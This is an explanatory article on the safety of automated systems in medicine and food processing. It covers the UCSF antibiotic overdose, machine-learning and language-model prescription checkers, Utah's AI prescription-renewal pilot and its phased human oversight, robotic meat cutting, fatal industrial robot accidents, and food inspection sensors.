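In July 2013, the University of California, San Francisco's children's hospital gave 16-year-old Pablo Garcia about 39 times his dose of an antibiotic, even though the hospital had rules, alerts, a pharmacist, a robot and barcode checks. He had come for a routine colonoscopy. HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015) reports that he had NEMO syndrome, a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the university, reconstructed the case in *The Overdose* (2015).

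To prevent infections, Garcia regularly took Septra, one tablet at a time. Each tablet contained 160 mg of trimethoprim, the ingredient that doctors use to calculate the dose. He weighed 38.6 kg, and for a child of that size the hospital's software expected an order by weight. A young doctor ordered 5 mg per kilogram:

*5 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 193 mg.*

No tablet contains 193 mg, so a pharmacist asked her to change the order to match the 160 mg tablet. She typed 160, but the unit on the screen was still milligrams per kilogram:

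*160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg, or about 38½ tablets.*

The software warned the doctor and then the pharmacist that the dose was too high, but both dismissed the warning. The hospital's pharmacy robot, installed in 2010 for $7 million, then packed exactly what the order specified. The writer Nicholas Carr argues on his blog Rough Type that a person packing the tablets would almost certainly have noticed that something was wrong.

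According to GBH (2016), the nurse on the ward, Brooke Levitt, did notice that the dose seemed large. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but scanned the barcode instead, and the screen confirmed the number of tablets. She wondered whether Garcia was part of a research programme, then gave him the tablets. After midnight he felt numbness and tingling all over his body. He later had a seizure, but he survived.

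| Point in the process | What happened | What could have stopped the overdose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's order | She entered 160 with the wrong unit | A limit on mg/kg that refuses the order, or a display of the number of tablets that she had to confirm |
| Doctor's alert | She dismissed it | Reading it, or a block that one click could not remove |
| Pharmacist's verification | He approved the order after a second alert | Comparing it with the 160 mg he had asked for, or a block that required a second pharmacist |
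| Packing | The robot packed 38½ tablets | A limit on tablets per dose, or a person looking at the package |
| Nurse's doubt | She did not ask anyone | A call to the pharmacy or the doctor |
| Barcode scan | The scan matched the order | A dose limit at the scanner, since the scan itself compared the tablets only with the order |

The simplest remedy is a hard limit, which blocks an order instead of only warning about it. Even a loose limit of 20 mg/kg for a single dose, four times what the doctor originally ordered, would have blocked an order for 160 mg/kg. Hospitals hesitate to impose hard limits because some patients need unusual doses, and a limit set just above the normal dose would delay their treatment. A much looser limit would rarely cause such delays and would still catch mistakes of this size.

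The case also shows why adding more people to a process may not make it much safer. All of the checks depended on the same mistyped order, but the nurse had reason to believe that a doctor and a pharmacist had already considered the dose, and the scan seemed to confirm it. Wachter also blames the number of alerts, which is so high that doctors and pharmacists learn to ignore them.

A bedside scan would have exposed the wrong drug in the Vanderbilt case, but in San Francisco it made a wrong order look correct.

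### Models that flag unusual orders

A rule tests only what somebody thought to write down. A machine-learning model can instead learn from a hospital's past orders which drugs and doses are usual for which patients. Given a new order, it estimates

*P(this order | this patient's age, ward, test results and other medicines)*

and flags the order if the probability is very low. Nobody has to write a rule for every drug. However, unusual orders are not always wrong, and wrong ones are not always unusual. A patient with a rare disease may need a dose the model has hardly ever seen. And if doctors at the hospital often forget to reduce a drug for weak kidneys, the full dose will look normal.

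Another approach is to train a model on orders that pharmacists changed. Corny, Rajkumar and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning-based clinical decision support system to identify prescriptions with a high risk of medication error*, combined such a model with written rules at a French hospital. They compared its scores with a pharmacist's review of 412 patients. Given one patient who needed the pharmacist to intervene and one who did not, the system gave the first patient the higher score about 81% of the time, compared with about 65% for the hospital's existing alerts and 50% for guessing. The improvement is substantial, but the study treated one pharmacist's judgement as the right answer.

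Because serious errors are rare, false alarms are a bigger problem than they appear from such figures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 orders contain a serious error, and a model catches 80% of them (its sensitivity) while wrongly flagging 10% of the other orders. It will catch 16 errors, miss four and raise 98 false alarms. Only about one warning in seven will be correct, so staff may start to dismiss them all.

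If the pharmacy uses the model only to choose which orders a pharmacist reads first, the pharmacist can still find the four missed errors later in the queue. Those errors would reach patients if the pharmacy released unflagged orders without a check, so a model may be accurate enough for sorting orders but not for approving any of them.

More accurate detection would not necessarily have prevented Garcia's overdose either, because the existing software flagged the extremely unusual order for 38½ tablets twice.

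### Language models that review prescriptions

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can process free text as well as coded entries. They may use details in a doctor's note that a conventional interaction checker would not, such as that a patient bleeds easily or stopped a drug last month. They can also explain why they flagged a prescription. Their output may contain false information or omit something important, so developers often have the model look up relevant passages in drug references before it answers.

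*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety in 16 clinical specialties* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared a large language model alone, pharmacists alone, and pharmacists using the model on 40 patient cases written for the study, which contained 91 prescribing errors. Pharmacists using the model did best, identifying 61% of the errors, and 57% of the problems they raised were real. For errors that could cause serious harm, their accuracy was about 1.5 times that of pharmacists alone.

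This is good evidence for giving pharmacists such a tool, but not for replacing them with it. Even the best arrangement missed about four errors in ten. The cases were also easier than real work in one way, because the researchers had included the relevant facts, whereas in a pharmacy the decisive fact may not be written down anywhere. The cases also averaged more than two errors each, while most ordinary prescriptions are fine, so a model that raised false alarms at the same rate in a pharmacy would have a far larger share of its alarms turn out to be false.

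### How Utah's AI renews prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah announced a programme that allows an AI system made by the company Doctronic to renew certain prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a new drug or change a dose. The Utah Department of Commerce describes the programme as the first state-approved one of its kind in the US (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

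Renewal is a narrower job than reviewing a new prescription, since a clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient has usually taken it without disaster. The system still has to find out whether anything has changed. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the steps:

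1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The system matches the name and reads the drug and dose from the photo. It then queries Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records, for anything more recent.
3. It asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, symptoms, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests that are due.
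4. It either recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

A case goes to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the answers conflict, or if the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system.

The original list covered 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It leaves out controlled substances, such as strong opioids, and Doctronic also removed all injections. Many entries are low-risk, including vitamins, hay fever tablets and laxatives, but others need care. Apixaban and rivaroxaban prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, and the right dose depends partly on how well the patient's kidneys work. Flecainide treats an irregular heartbeat but can cause a dangerous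 heart rhythm in patients with certain heart diseases.

For drugs like these, the system has the same difficulty as any other program that checks prescriptions. The photo and Surescripts can show what the patient was prescribed, but much of the rest comes from the patient's answers, and a patient may not know that their kidney function has fallen. In May 2026 the state considered whether to require access to the health record at the patient's regular clinic. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the benefits of this access against how much information doctors normally have when they renew a prescription. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that the state prepared for its medical licensing board, lists improved requirements on health records among the changes to the pilot.

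### From prior approval to sampling

The agreement reduces human oversight in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system sends the renewal and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that, doctors review a sample of 5–10% of the renewals sent each month.

Published accounts of these phases differ. Fortune (2026) reports that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, which would be a much longer test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of only 10% of cases. The state's letter of April 2026 supports the agreement's version, in which a clinician reviews renewals soon after the system issues them.

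Later review may come too late to protect the patient. The pharmacy may be able to stop a bad renewal if a doctor spots it the same day. With monthly sampling, the patient may already have taken the drug for weeks before the case is reviewed, and at least 90% of cases would never be reviewed.

### Results so far

Fierce Healthcare reports results from the first five months, when a doctor still reviewed every case. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a doctor, who considered this appropriate in 69% of those cases and too cautious in 31%. For every 1,000 requests, this means:

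| AI's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Pass to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87 (too cautious) |

The first reviewer judged that 258 requests needed more attention. The system caught 193 of them (75%) and missed 65. Those 65 matter most, because the renewals would have gone out without a doctor's approval if the system had been working alone. TechTarget gives confirmatory lab results as an example of what the doctors wanted.

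A second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals and usually agreed with the AI, so at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommendations. If only the remaining 3% count as mistakes, the system caught about 90% of the requests that needed attention. That figure is probably too favourable, because the second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had objected, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also have a second doctor review some of the renewals the first had approved.

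Agreement between doctors and the system does not show that a renewal was safe. The doctors judged the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had failed to ask about. They also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation. According to its slides for the licensing board, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging, but it has the same limitation if the reviewers and the AI all see the same incomplete history.

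These figures are more useful than the one the company publicised earlier, which did not concern renewals. Fortune reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. According to the agreement, that number comes from the company's study of 500 urgent-care video visits and measures how often treatment plans matched. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of those visits.

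The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, about three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. Doctronic had rated the risk in disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

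Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals where it had been too cautious. This could spare some of the 87 patients in the table an unnecessary wait. But unless the system also gets better at distinguishing them from the 193 that doctors rightly wanted to see, it would approve some of those too. The state's AI office welcomed the caution and wrote about reducing it, "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

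### Objections and present state

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it started. They argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that without a reassessment a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

Doctronic, by contrast, argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, or by working through a standard list of questions. The two accounts are compatible, since the board describes what a renewal should involve and the company describes what often happens. If the company is right about ordinary practice, an AI that asks about side effects every time could be an improvement even if it is worse than a careful doctor. The pilot cannot yet show whether it is an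 improvement, because it compares the AI with doctors who are reviewing its work, not with renewals at ordinary clinics.

The state refused to suspend the pilot, arguing that the programme already met the standard of care because a doctor was approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That answers the objection only for the first phase, but the board's concern applies mainly to the later phases. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported the call for suspension, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

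In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In October, a doctor still had to approve each one, according to *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026). The state has set up a working group with the board. *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (HealthDay, 2026) reports that the state has also dropped two drugs from the list.

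Utah has approved other pilots. August AI will also renew prescriptions, and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) notes that its system screens patients for suicidal thoughts as well as drug interactions. Nolla Health's app chooses a first treatment for acne, rather than only renewing one, using photographs of the patient's face and a medical history. It may prescribe only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, and reviews those for the next 400 afterwards, each week. After that, a doctor reviews at least 10% each month. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

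## Robots that cut, sort and handle food

Food plants had robots stacking boxes long before they had machines that could bone a carcass. Boxes of vegetables, like sealed packs of tablets, are stiff, flat-sided and uniform in size, so the robot only has to know where each one is. Carcasses are harder to handle because they differ in size and shape, their joints are hidden under muscle and skin, the meat shifts as the blade goes through it, and a bad cut, unlike a dropped box, can't be put right.

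*Motion Generation for Food Topping Challenge 2024* (2025) covers two jobs in which robots handle loose food without cutting it: serving salmon roe and picking up fried chicken. Roe bursts if the robot presses too hard, and each piece of chicken needs a different grip.

### One cut, step by step

To separate a chicken's wing from its body, a worker cuts through the shoulder, between two roughly ball-shaped bones. Each processing plant needs this cut on about 300,000 chickens a day, and workers make it standing in rooms kept at 4 to 10 °C, according to *Towards Automated Chicken Deboning via Learning-based Dynamically-Adaptive 6-DoF Multi-Material Cutting* (Yang, Hu and Ravichandar, 2025).

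A machine first scans the bird. A camera captures only the outside, so software estimates where the joint is from the bird's visible features. (Some machines for lamb use X-rays instead, which show the bones directly.) The software then plans the knife's path and its angle at each point, and the robot cuts.

There is little room for error. In the team's laboratory model, two clay balls stood in for the bones and sand for the meat. The gap between the balls was 8 mm, so a knife in the middle had less than 4 mm to spare on either side, yet the balls could be 10 mm from their estimated position. The robot therefore has to correct its path during the cut:

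*next knife position = planned position + correction.*

A learned policy updates the correction at every step, using the knife's current position, the next planned position, the previous correction and the force on the blade. Bone resists a knife more than meat does, so a rise in force suggests the blade has touched bone. The team trained the policy in a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. The score rewarded avoiding bone and penalised large corrections. The simulated forces were realistic only relative to one another, so the team rounded all force readings to a coarse scale.

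| Cuts that avoided bone | Fixed path | Learned correction, no force readings | Learned correction with force readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator (50 cuts) | 20% | 54% | 80% |
| Clay and sand (20 cuts) | 5% | 35% | 75% |
| Real chicken shoulders | 10% | Not reported | 50% |

Force feedback clearly helps, but the robot is far from ready for use in a plant. Half the cuts on real shoulders hit bone or cartilage, and 30% left fragments weighing at least 0.05 g. At that rate, a plant cutting 300,000 birds a day would produce such fragments from 90,000 of them.

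The fixed path came from a 2012 study of robotic deboning at Georgia Tech. *Robot uses 3-D imaging and sensor-based cutting technology to debone poultry* (Robinson, 2012) described a Georgia Tech prototype as greatly reducing the risk of bone fragments. The later result makes that claim look optimistic, although the new test may not have reproduced everything the prototype could do.

Force feedback also cannot detect bone until the blade touches it. RoboNinja, an earlier system for cutting fruit such as avocados, locates the stone by bumping into it. When the Georgia Tech team tried this method on their model, the knife damaged the softer "bone", and in one run it kept cutting deeper.

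### When the estimate is wrong

The LEAP III system, made by the New Zealand company Scott Technology, X-rays a lamb carcass, counts the ribs and cuts between two of them to separate the shoulder from the loin. If it cuts one rib too far along, loin meat stays on the shoulder and sells for less. Green, Bryan and Fischer (2013), in *LEAP III Ovine X-ray Primal Cutting System, Ex-post Review*, priced this meat at $19.00 per kilogram on the loin and $8.60 on the shoulder, so every 100 g left on the shoulder loses about a dollar.

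Bone fragments can injure the person who eats the meat, and a worker trimming the piece may not notice them. If a person or machine punctures the gut while opening the belly on the slaughter floor, bacteria such as *Salmonella* can spill onto the carcass, and the blade may carry them to the next one. The gut has already been removed by the time machines bone the chilled carcass.

The estimate can also be wrong even when the scan is right. *JBS Fully Automated X-Ray Lamb Middle System* (Starling, 2014) describes this problem at a plant in Bordertown, Australia, where Scott had installed its machines. To get a clear picture, the system measured the ribs on the right side of the carcass and assumed that the left side matched. But the metal hooks holding the carcasses made many of them stiffen lopsidedly. Staff measured 30 carcasses and found the two sides out of line by 5 mm in 57% of them and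 by 10 mm in 20%. The gap between ribs is only about 10 mm, so a cut that was correct on the right could hit a rib on the left.

The machine's readings did not show that anything was wrong, and staff had to measure the carcasses by hand to find the cause. An X-ray of both sides would not have solved the problem, because the cutter could not follow a lopsided ribcage. Plastic hooks helped, but the hide puller and the way staff packed the chillers also contributed to the problem. The first machine began cutting carcasses in August 2013, and it took until May 2014 for everyone to accept the results.

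### Speed, yield and errors

Most performance figures come from the companies that make the machines. *LEAP III Sensing and Stabilisation Upgrade* (Soundy, 2024) reports for Scott on lamb, and *KPC Scribing Project* (Ali, 2025) reports for Intelligent Robotics on beef. Intelligent Robotics' robot scribes the carcass, sawing shallow guide cuts through bone before workers remove the meat. Both reports also draw on audits by Greenleaf Enterprises, the consultancy behind the 2013 lamb study. For pork, *Vision-Guided Robots Find a Role in Food Production* (Vision Systems Design) repeats a claim by Mayekawa, which makes a machine that uses X-rays to help bone hams.

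| Task | Type of evidence | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken: cutting the shoulder | Laboratory (Yang, Hu and Ravichandar) | Not reported | 50% of cuts hit bone or cartilage |
| Pork: boning hams | Maker's claim (Vision Systems Design) | 500 hams an hour | 10 workers instead of 20 |
| Lamb: dividing the carcass | Plant data, partly audited (Soundy) | 10 carcasses a minute | 2.2% of X-ray images misread; net gain of $0.31–0.67 per carcass over manual cutting |
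| Beef: scribing | Plant data, partly audited (Ali) | The plant's normal line speed | Cuts within 1.5 mm on average |

The lamb figures are the most informative because they include error rates. Scott alternated its older image software with a new AI version at an Australian plant, and people then checked the images. The old software misread 130 of 2,760 images (4.7%), and the AI misread 78 of 3,480 (2.2%). The AI's error rate varied from 0.8% to 4.6% between batches. At the plant's rate of 10,800 carcasses a day, an error rate of 2.2% would mean about 240 misread carcasses. The old software's most common error was missing the first rib and counting the second as the first, which shifts the cut by a whole rib.

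The lamb machine's advantage over people is smaller than its advertising suggests. Scott Automation's *X-Ray Primal System* promises cuts "superior to anything produced by a human operator". In the 2013 study, consultants sampled 2,748 of the 14,030 carcasses that the machine cut over three days, and estimated that it found the correct rib only 1.0% more accurately than workers had. Errors in the shoulder cut cost the plant $0.36 per carcass with the machine and $0.38 by hand. Plant supervisors saw less accurate manual cutting the following week, so the workers may have been cutting better than usual when the consultants measured them.

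The machine's main strength was that its cuts on the leg varied less, so the plant could move the cutting line closer to the bone and recover more meat. The net benefit in the study was $1.32 to $1.49 per carcass, about 22% less than forecast, mostly because the plant chose different leg cuts from those in the forecast.

Accuracy figures in the trade press are also higher than some of the maker's own measurements. Hardin reports in the magazine *Vision Systems Design* that the lamb machines in New Zealand are consistently more than 98% accurate. Starling reports that the maker, Scott, measured 94.9% at an Australian plant in 2013, counting both sides of the ribcage.

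For beef, the average error was 1.5 mm, well within the target of 5 mm, but a few cuts could still have been very bad. Ali does not report how many sides of beef workers had to cut again, which would show how much of the job the robot does alone. The robot was available more than 96% of the time. Downtime of 4% would be about 19 minutes in an eight-hour shift, during which the plant must either stop the line or find someone who can still scribe by hand. A second Australian plant is using a version of the robot and, according to Country News, was halfway through an 18-month trial with encouraging early results.

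### Cleaning and contamination

A food robot has to withstand washing with water and harsh chemicals, often every day. At Bordertown, the plant's cleaning chemicals made small pits in the blades, which grew into cracks. At least ten blades broke, each with a list price of $5,000, and Scott had to develop a new metal for them. Starling does not mention metal in the meat, but a breaking blade could leave some there.

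Lubrication is a similar problem. The lamb machine's bearings need lubricant partly to protect them from the cleaning chemicals, but Soundy reports that grease blocked the supply lines in the cold. The replacement system delivers oil more consistently and has lights that show when a cartridge needs changing. Worn seals and conveyor belts can also shed plastic or rubber into food, so staff have to inspect them even when they seem to work normally.

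Bacteria are harder to detect than a broken blade. *Listeria monocytogenes*, which can kill elderly people and cause miscarriages, grows at refrigerator temperatures and can persist in joints, hollow rollers and other places where wet food residue collects. Each joint on a robot is therefore another place to clean. Covers can keep water out of the motors, but a torn cover can trap dirty water inside.

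In 2008, a listeriosis outbreak killed more than 20 people in Canada. Investigators traced it to sliced meats from a Maple Leaf Foods plant in Toronto, and the company recalled the plant's products. It concluded that the likely source was bacteria deep inside its slicing machines, where routine cleaning did not reach. The slicers were not robots, but the same thing could happen in any machine that staff cannot fully take apart. Because a machine that looks clean can still contain bacteria, plants swab equipment as well as inspecting the food.

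Automation can make some cutting cleaner. A bandsaw spreads bone dust over the meat, about 20 g per lamb carcass in the 2013 study. The lamb machine uses circular knives that pass between the ribs, and the consultants assumed this would remove 90% of the dust.

### What automation removes and adds for workers

Many meat plant workers get hurt even without robots. The US Government Accountability Office reported 5.7 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in American meat and poultry plants in 2013, down from 9.8 in 2004 but still above the rate for manufacturing as a whole. Repeated cutting strains hands and shoulders. For beef scribing, the Australian Meat Processor Corporation (AMPC) also lists saw cuts and noise above 85 decibels as hazards.

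A robot can remove much of this exposure. Ali reports that scribing by hand stopped and that noise around the station fell from 86 to 70 decibels. Ali also claims that workers now spend no time exposed to powered saws, but lists blade replacement among the common causes of interruptions. People still have to approach the saws to replace blades, and their safety depends on whether the machine can start while they are there.

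Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reports that industrial robots killed or injured 355 people across all industries in South Korea between 2011 and 2020, and that 29 of them died. In 53% of cases the robot caught or trapped the person, and in 34% it struck them. In one later case, a woman was cleaning robotic equipment when a colleague accidentally started it, and the arm killed her.

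### The death at the pepper plant

On 7 November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, grabbed a man and pressed him against a conveyor belt. He died of head and chest injuries. CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) reports that he worked for a company that installs robots and had come to check whether this one worked properly. The robot moved boxes of bell peppers onto pallets and, according to the police, did not use advanced AI.

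Police at first believed the robot's sensor had mistaken the man for a box, but an official later rejected this explanation. Security video showed him walking up with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the robot. Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* reports that early evidence pointed more to human error than to a fault in the machine, but police were still investigating possible defects and unsafe design. These findings are from the first two days and do not establish the final cause.

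If the official was right, the sensor detected a box, as intended, but nothing stopped the arm from closing on the person holding it. "Human error" is therefore an incomplete explanation, because a technician testing a sensor will predictably stand near it and may well hold a box in front of it.

### Guards, lockout and limits on force and speed

The usual protection is to keep people away from a moving robot. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, contrasts traditional robots, which work inside cages, with newer ones that share a space with people. Opening a cage's gate normally triggers a switch that stops the robot.

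Guards protect people only while they are in place. WorkSafe Victoria's *$325,000 fine for poultry farm worker death* (2026) describes how a conveyor that carried manure out of an Australian chicken shed crushed a man to death in March 2023. Workers sometimes removed a guard to check and adjust the belt. If a routine job requires removing the guard, the machine needs a different guard or a way to do the job with the guard in place.

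Lockout is the main protection during cleaning and repairs. The worker switches the machine off, cuts its power and air supply, and releases any stored energy, for instance by lowering a raised arm. Each person working on the machine then puts their own padlock on the switch and keeps the key, so that a colleague cannot restart the machine by mistake. They also try to start it to confirm that it has no power.

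A case study in the Korean magazine *The Safety Technology* describes how a worker died in 2005 while cleaning a chiller at a chicken plant without lockout. The chiller was running, and its rotating blades trapped him against the wall of the tank. The foreman had to go to a control panel elsewhere to switch it off. The case study recommends locking the starting switch during cleaning, putting an emergency stop within reach and fitting a guard rail.

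Technicians need the power on to test a sensor, so lockout alone would not have solved the problem at Goseong. Robots have a slow manual mode for such work, usually limited to 250 mm per second. The technician holds a switch, and the robot can move only while the switch is half pressed. The arm stops if the technician lets go or clenches the switch in panic.

Robots that share a space with people need limits during normal work too. One method is to measure how far away the nearest person is and stop the robot before they can reach it:

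*safe distance = person's speed × time to detect and stop + distance the robot travels in that time.*

If a person walks at 1.6 m per second and the robot needs half a second to detect them and stop, the person covers 0.8 m in that time. A robot moving towards them at up to 1 m per second could add 0.5 m, so the safe distance is 1.3 m, plus a margin for measurement errors. The machine, rather than a live supervisor, has to detect the danger.

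Another method is to limit the robot's force, so that a collision causes at most a bruise. That works for a padded arm but not for a knife. A force of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, is harmless when spread over a square centimetre of skin. The pressure is a thousand times higher when the same force acts along 10 mm of a blade with an edge 0.01 mm wide.

*Safely and Autonomously Cutting Meat with a Collaborative Robot Arm* (2024) tested a robot that cut pork alongside human partners, but only as a laboratory proof of concept. In a plant, a robot with a blade still needs a guard or enough distance from people to stop before anyone can touch it.

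## Machines that inspect food for disease and contamination

An inspection machine has to separate food that is fit to eat from food that isn't, whereas the X-ray machine on a lamb line only has to locate the ribs so that the blade can pass between them. An inspection machine can judge food only by what its sensor measures, so a steel splinter, a strip of clear plastic and a diseased liver may each need a different sensor. Bacteria make far more people ill than any of these, but machines on the line mostly can't detect them.

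### What each sensor can find

| Sensor | What it measures | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Visible colour and shape | Bruises, discoloured organs, smears of faeces | Anything hidden or too similar in colour |
| Metal detector | Disturbance of a magnetic field | Metal, including pieces inside the food | Bone, glass, plastic, very small metal fragments |
| X-ray | How much radiation the material absorbs | Metal, glass, stones, hard bone | Light plastic, wood, soft bone |
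| Hyperspectral camera | Reflected light at many wavelengths | Plastic, wood or faeces on the surface | Objects more than a few millimetres deep |

Metal detectors and X-ray systems partly make up for each other's weaknesses. According to *Hyperspectral Imaging for Identifying Foreign Objects on Pork Belly*, metal detectors struggle with small fragments embedded in meat, and X-ray systems struggle with low-density materials. A wood splinter absorbs about as little radiation as the meat around it, so it barely shows in the X-ray image.

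A hyperspectral camera distinguishes materials by how they reflect light. It records a full spectrum at each point, often including infrared, while an ordinary camera records only three colours. Clear plastic on chicken may be almost invisible to the eye but reflect infrared light quite differently from the meat. In their review *Artificial intelligence in poultry processing*, Tushar and Mostafa (2026) describe a laboratory system trained on about 879,000 measurements of clean chicken meat. Tested on 30 foreign materials in pieces as small as 2 mm, it classified 96.5% of objects correctly.

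However, the light does not reach far into meat. In an experiment described in *A Review of Recent Advances*, the system could distinguish bone fragments 20 to 30 mm long under 3 mm of chicken breast but not under 9 mm. Processing the images differently gave 93.3% accuracy, but the researchers used only five fragments.

Some cameras use fluorescence, in which traces of faeces glow under a particular light. Tushar and Mostafa report that one such system, tested on 404 chicken carcasses, found spots of contamination that people could not see, some of which tested positive for *Salmonella*. The glow indicates a risk of contamination rather than the bacteria themselves, so the system may flag meat that carries no *Salmonella* and miss meat that carries plenty.

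### Bacteria and the cooking step

According to *Assessment of low pathogenic avian influenza virus transmission via raw poultry meat*, the European Food Safety Authority concluded that visual inspection of poultry cannot detect any of the main public health hazards. A bird that carries *Salmonella* usually looks healthy, so a better camera or a more attentive inspector would not solve the problem.

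Sensors can estimate the total number of bacteria on meat from changes the bacteria cause as they grow. Tushar and Mostafa cite a study of 402 chicken fillets in which the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about ten. This was accurate enough to tell fresh meat from spoiled meat 94% of the time, but not to rule out a few dangerous bacteria.

Laboratory tests can identify bacteria, but a culture usually takes a day or more, and the plant can test only a sample of packs. If 1% of packs contained *Salmonella*, a plant that tested 60 would miss the contamination about 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰). Sampling can therefore show that a process has gone badly wrong, but it cannot confirm that each pack is safe.

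Food plants rely mainly on process control to keep food safe, using a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A plant lists what could make its food unsafe and identifies the steps at which it can prevent or remove each hazard. For each of these steps, it sets a measurable limit, monitors whether the process stays within that limit, and decides in advance what to do if it doesn't.

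Take a plant that cooks chicken pieces for sandwiches. Cooking is a critical control point because raw chicken may carry *Salmonella* and *Listeria*. A common limit is 70 °C at the centre of the thickest piece for two minutes, which kills all but about one in a million *Listeria*. A widely used approximation shows what happens at other temperatures:

*number of tenfold reductions = 3 × minutes × 10^((temperature − 70) ÷ 7.5).*

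Holding chicken at 70 °C for two minutes leaves one bacterium in a million alive. Two minutes at 67 °C leaves about one in 250, but the difference isn't visible in the cooked meat.

Because the plant can't put a thermometer in every piece, staff test beforehand which oven temperature and belt speed will heat even the thickest, coldest piece to the required temperature. Sensors then continuously record the oven temperature and belt speed, and staff probe a few pieces by hand to confirm that the settings still work.

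If a burner fails and the oven cools, the control system automatically sounds an alarm and stops the belt. Staff set aside all chicken that was in the oven or left it after the last good temperature reading, repair the burner and record what happened. The person designated in the plant's HACCP plan, typically a quality manager, decides what to do with the affected batch and may have it cooked again or destroyed. Cooking it again would kill *Listeria*, but some other bacteria leave toxins that survive heat, so the manager has to find out how long the chicken stayed warm.

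The machine can safely stop the belt alone because a needless stop wastes only time and some chicken. Releasing the batch is riskier because the plant cannot undo that decision once people have eaten the food.

### Cameras compared with veterinarians and inspectors

Inspectors still check carcasses by eye for disease and contamination, and cameras could take over some of that work. Researchers measure a camera's sensitivity, the share of diseased or contaminated carcasses it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy, clean ones it lets through. Both measures depend on the reference, which is what the researchers treat as the correct answer.

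*High Throughput Spectral Imaging System for Wholesomeness Inspection of Chicken* (Chao, Yang and colleagues, 2008) describes the best-known poultry trial. The researchers installed a camera on a commercial line running at 140 birds a minute. It measured light reflected at two wavelengths to find birds with severe infection or poisoning by bacterial toxins, which darkens the whole carcass. The trial did not test for local defects or faeces.

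The camera inspected more than 100,000 birds over two shifts. Tushar and Mostafa quote its accuracy alongside that number, but a veterinarian checked only 43,878 of the birds. The camera missed three of the 78 diseased birds in that group. With so few diseased birds, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. The camera also flagged 164 healthy birds, about two-thirds of all the birds it flagged in the checked periods.

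Newer poultry systems cover more kinds of defect. Majewski, Fagertun and colleagues (2025), in *VetInspector an automated tool for post-mortem inspection of broiler chicken*, describe Danish camera stations that inspect each bird's exterior, organs, hygiene and feet. They report no accuracy figures, but the cameras can score sores on every foot that is in the right position, while staff score only 100 feet per flock.

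Studies of pigs often focus on the lungs. In *Scoring Enzootic Pneumonia-like Lesions in Slaughtered Pigs*, Hattab, Porrello and colleagues (2023) compared a neural network's assessment of photographs of 441 lungs with the findings of a veterinarian who had looked at and felt the lungs. The network missed 39 of 261 diseased lungs, but 34 of the 39 had only the smallest grade of lesion. Another veterinarian had taken the photographs by hand, and the team excluded badly torn lungs, so the task would be harder with a fixed camera on a fast line. *Cross-species AI* reports similar accuracy for a network trained on pigs and tested on photographs of lamb lungs.

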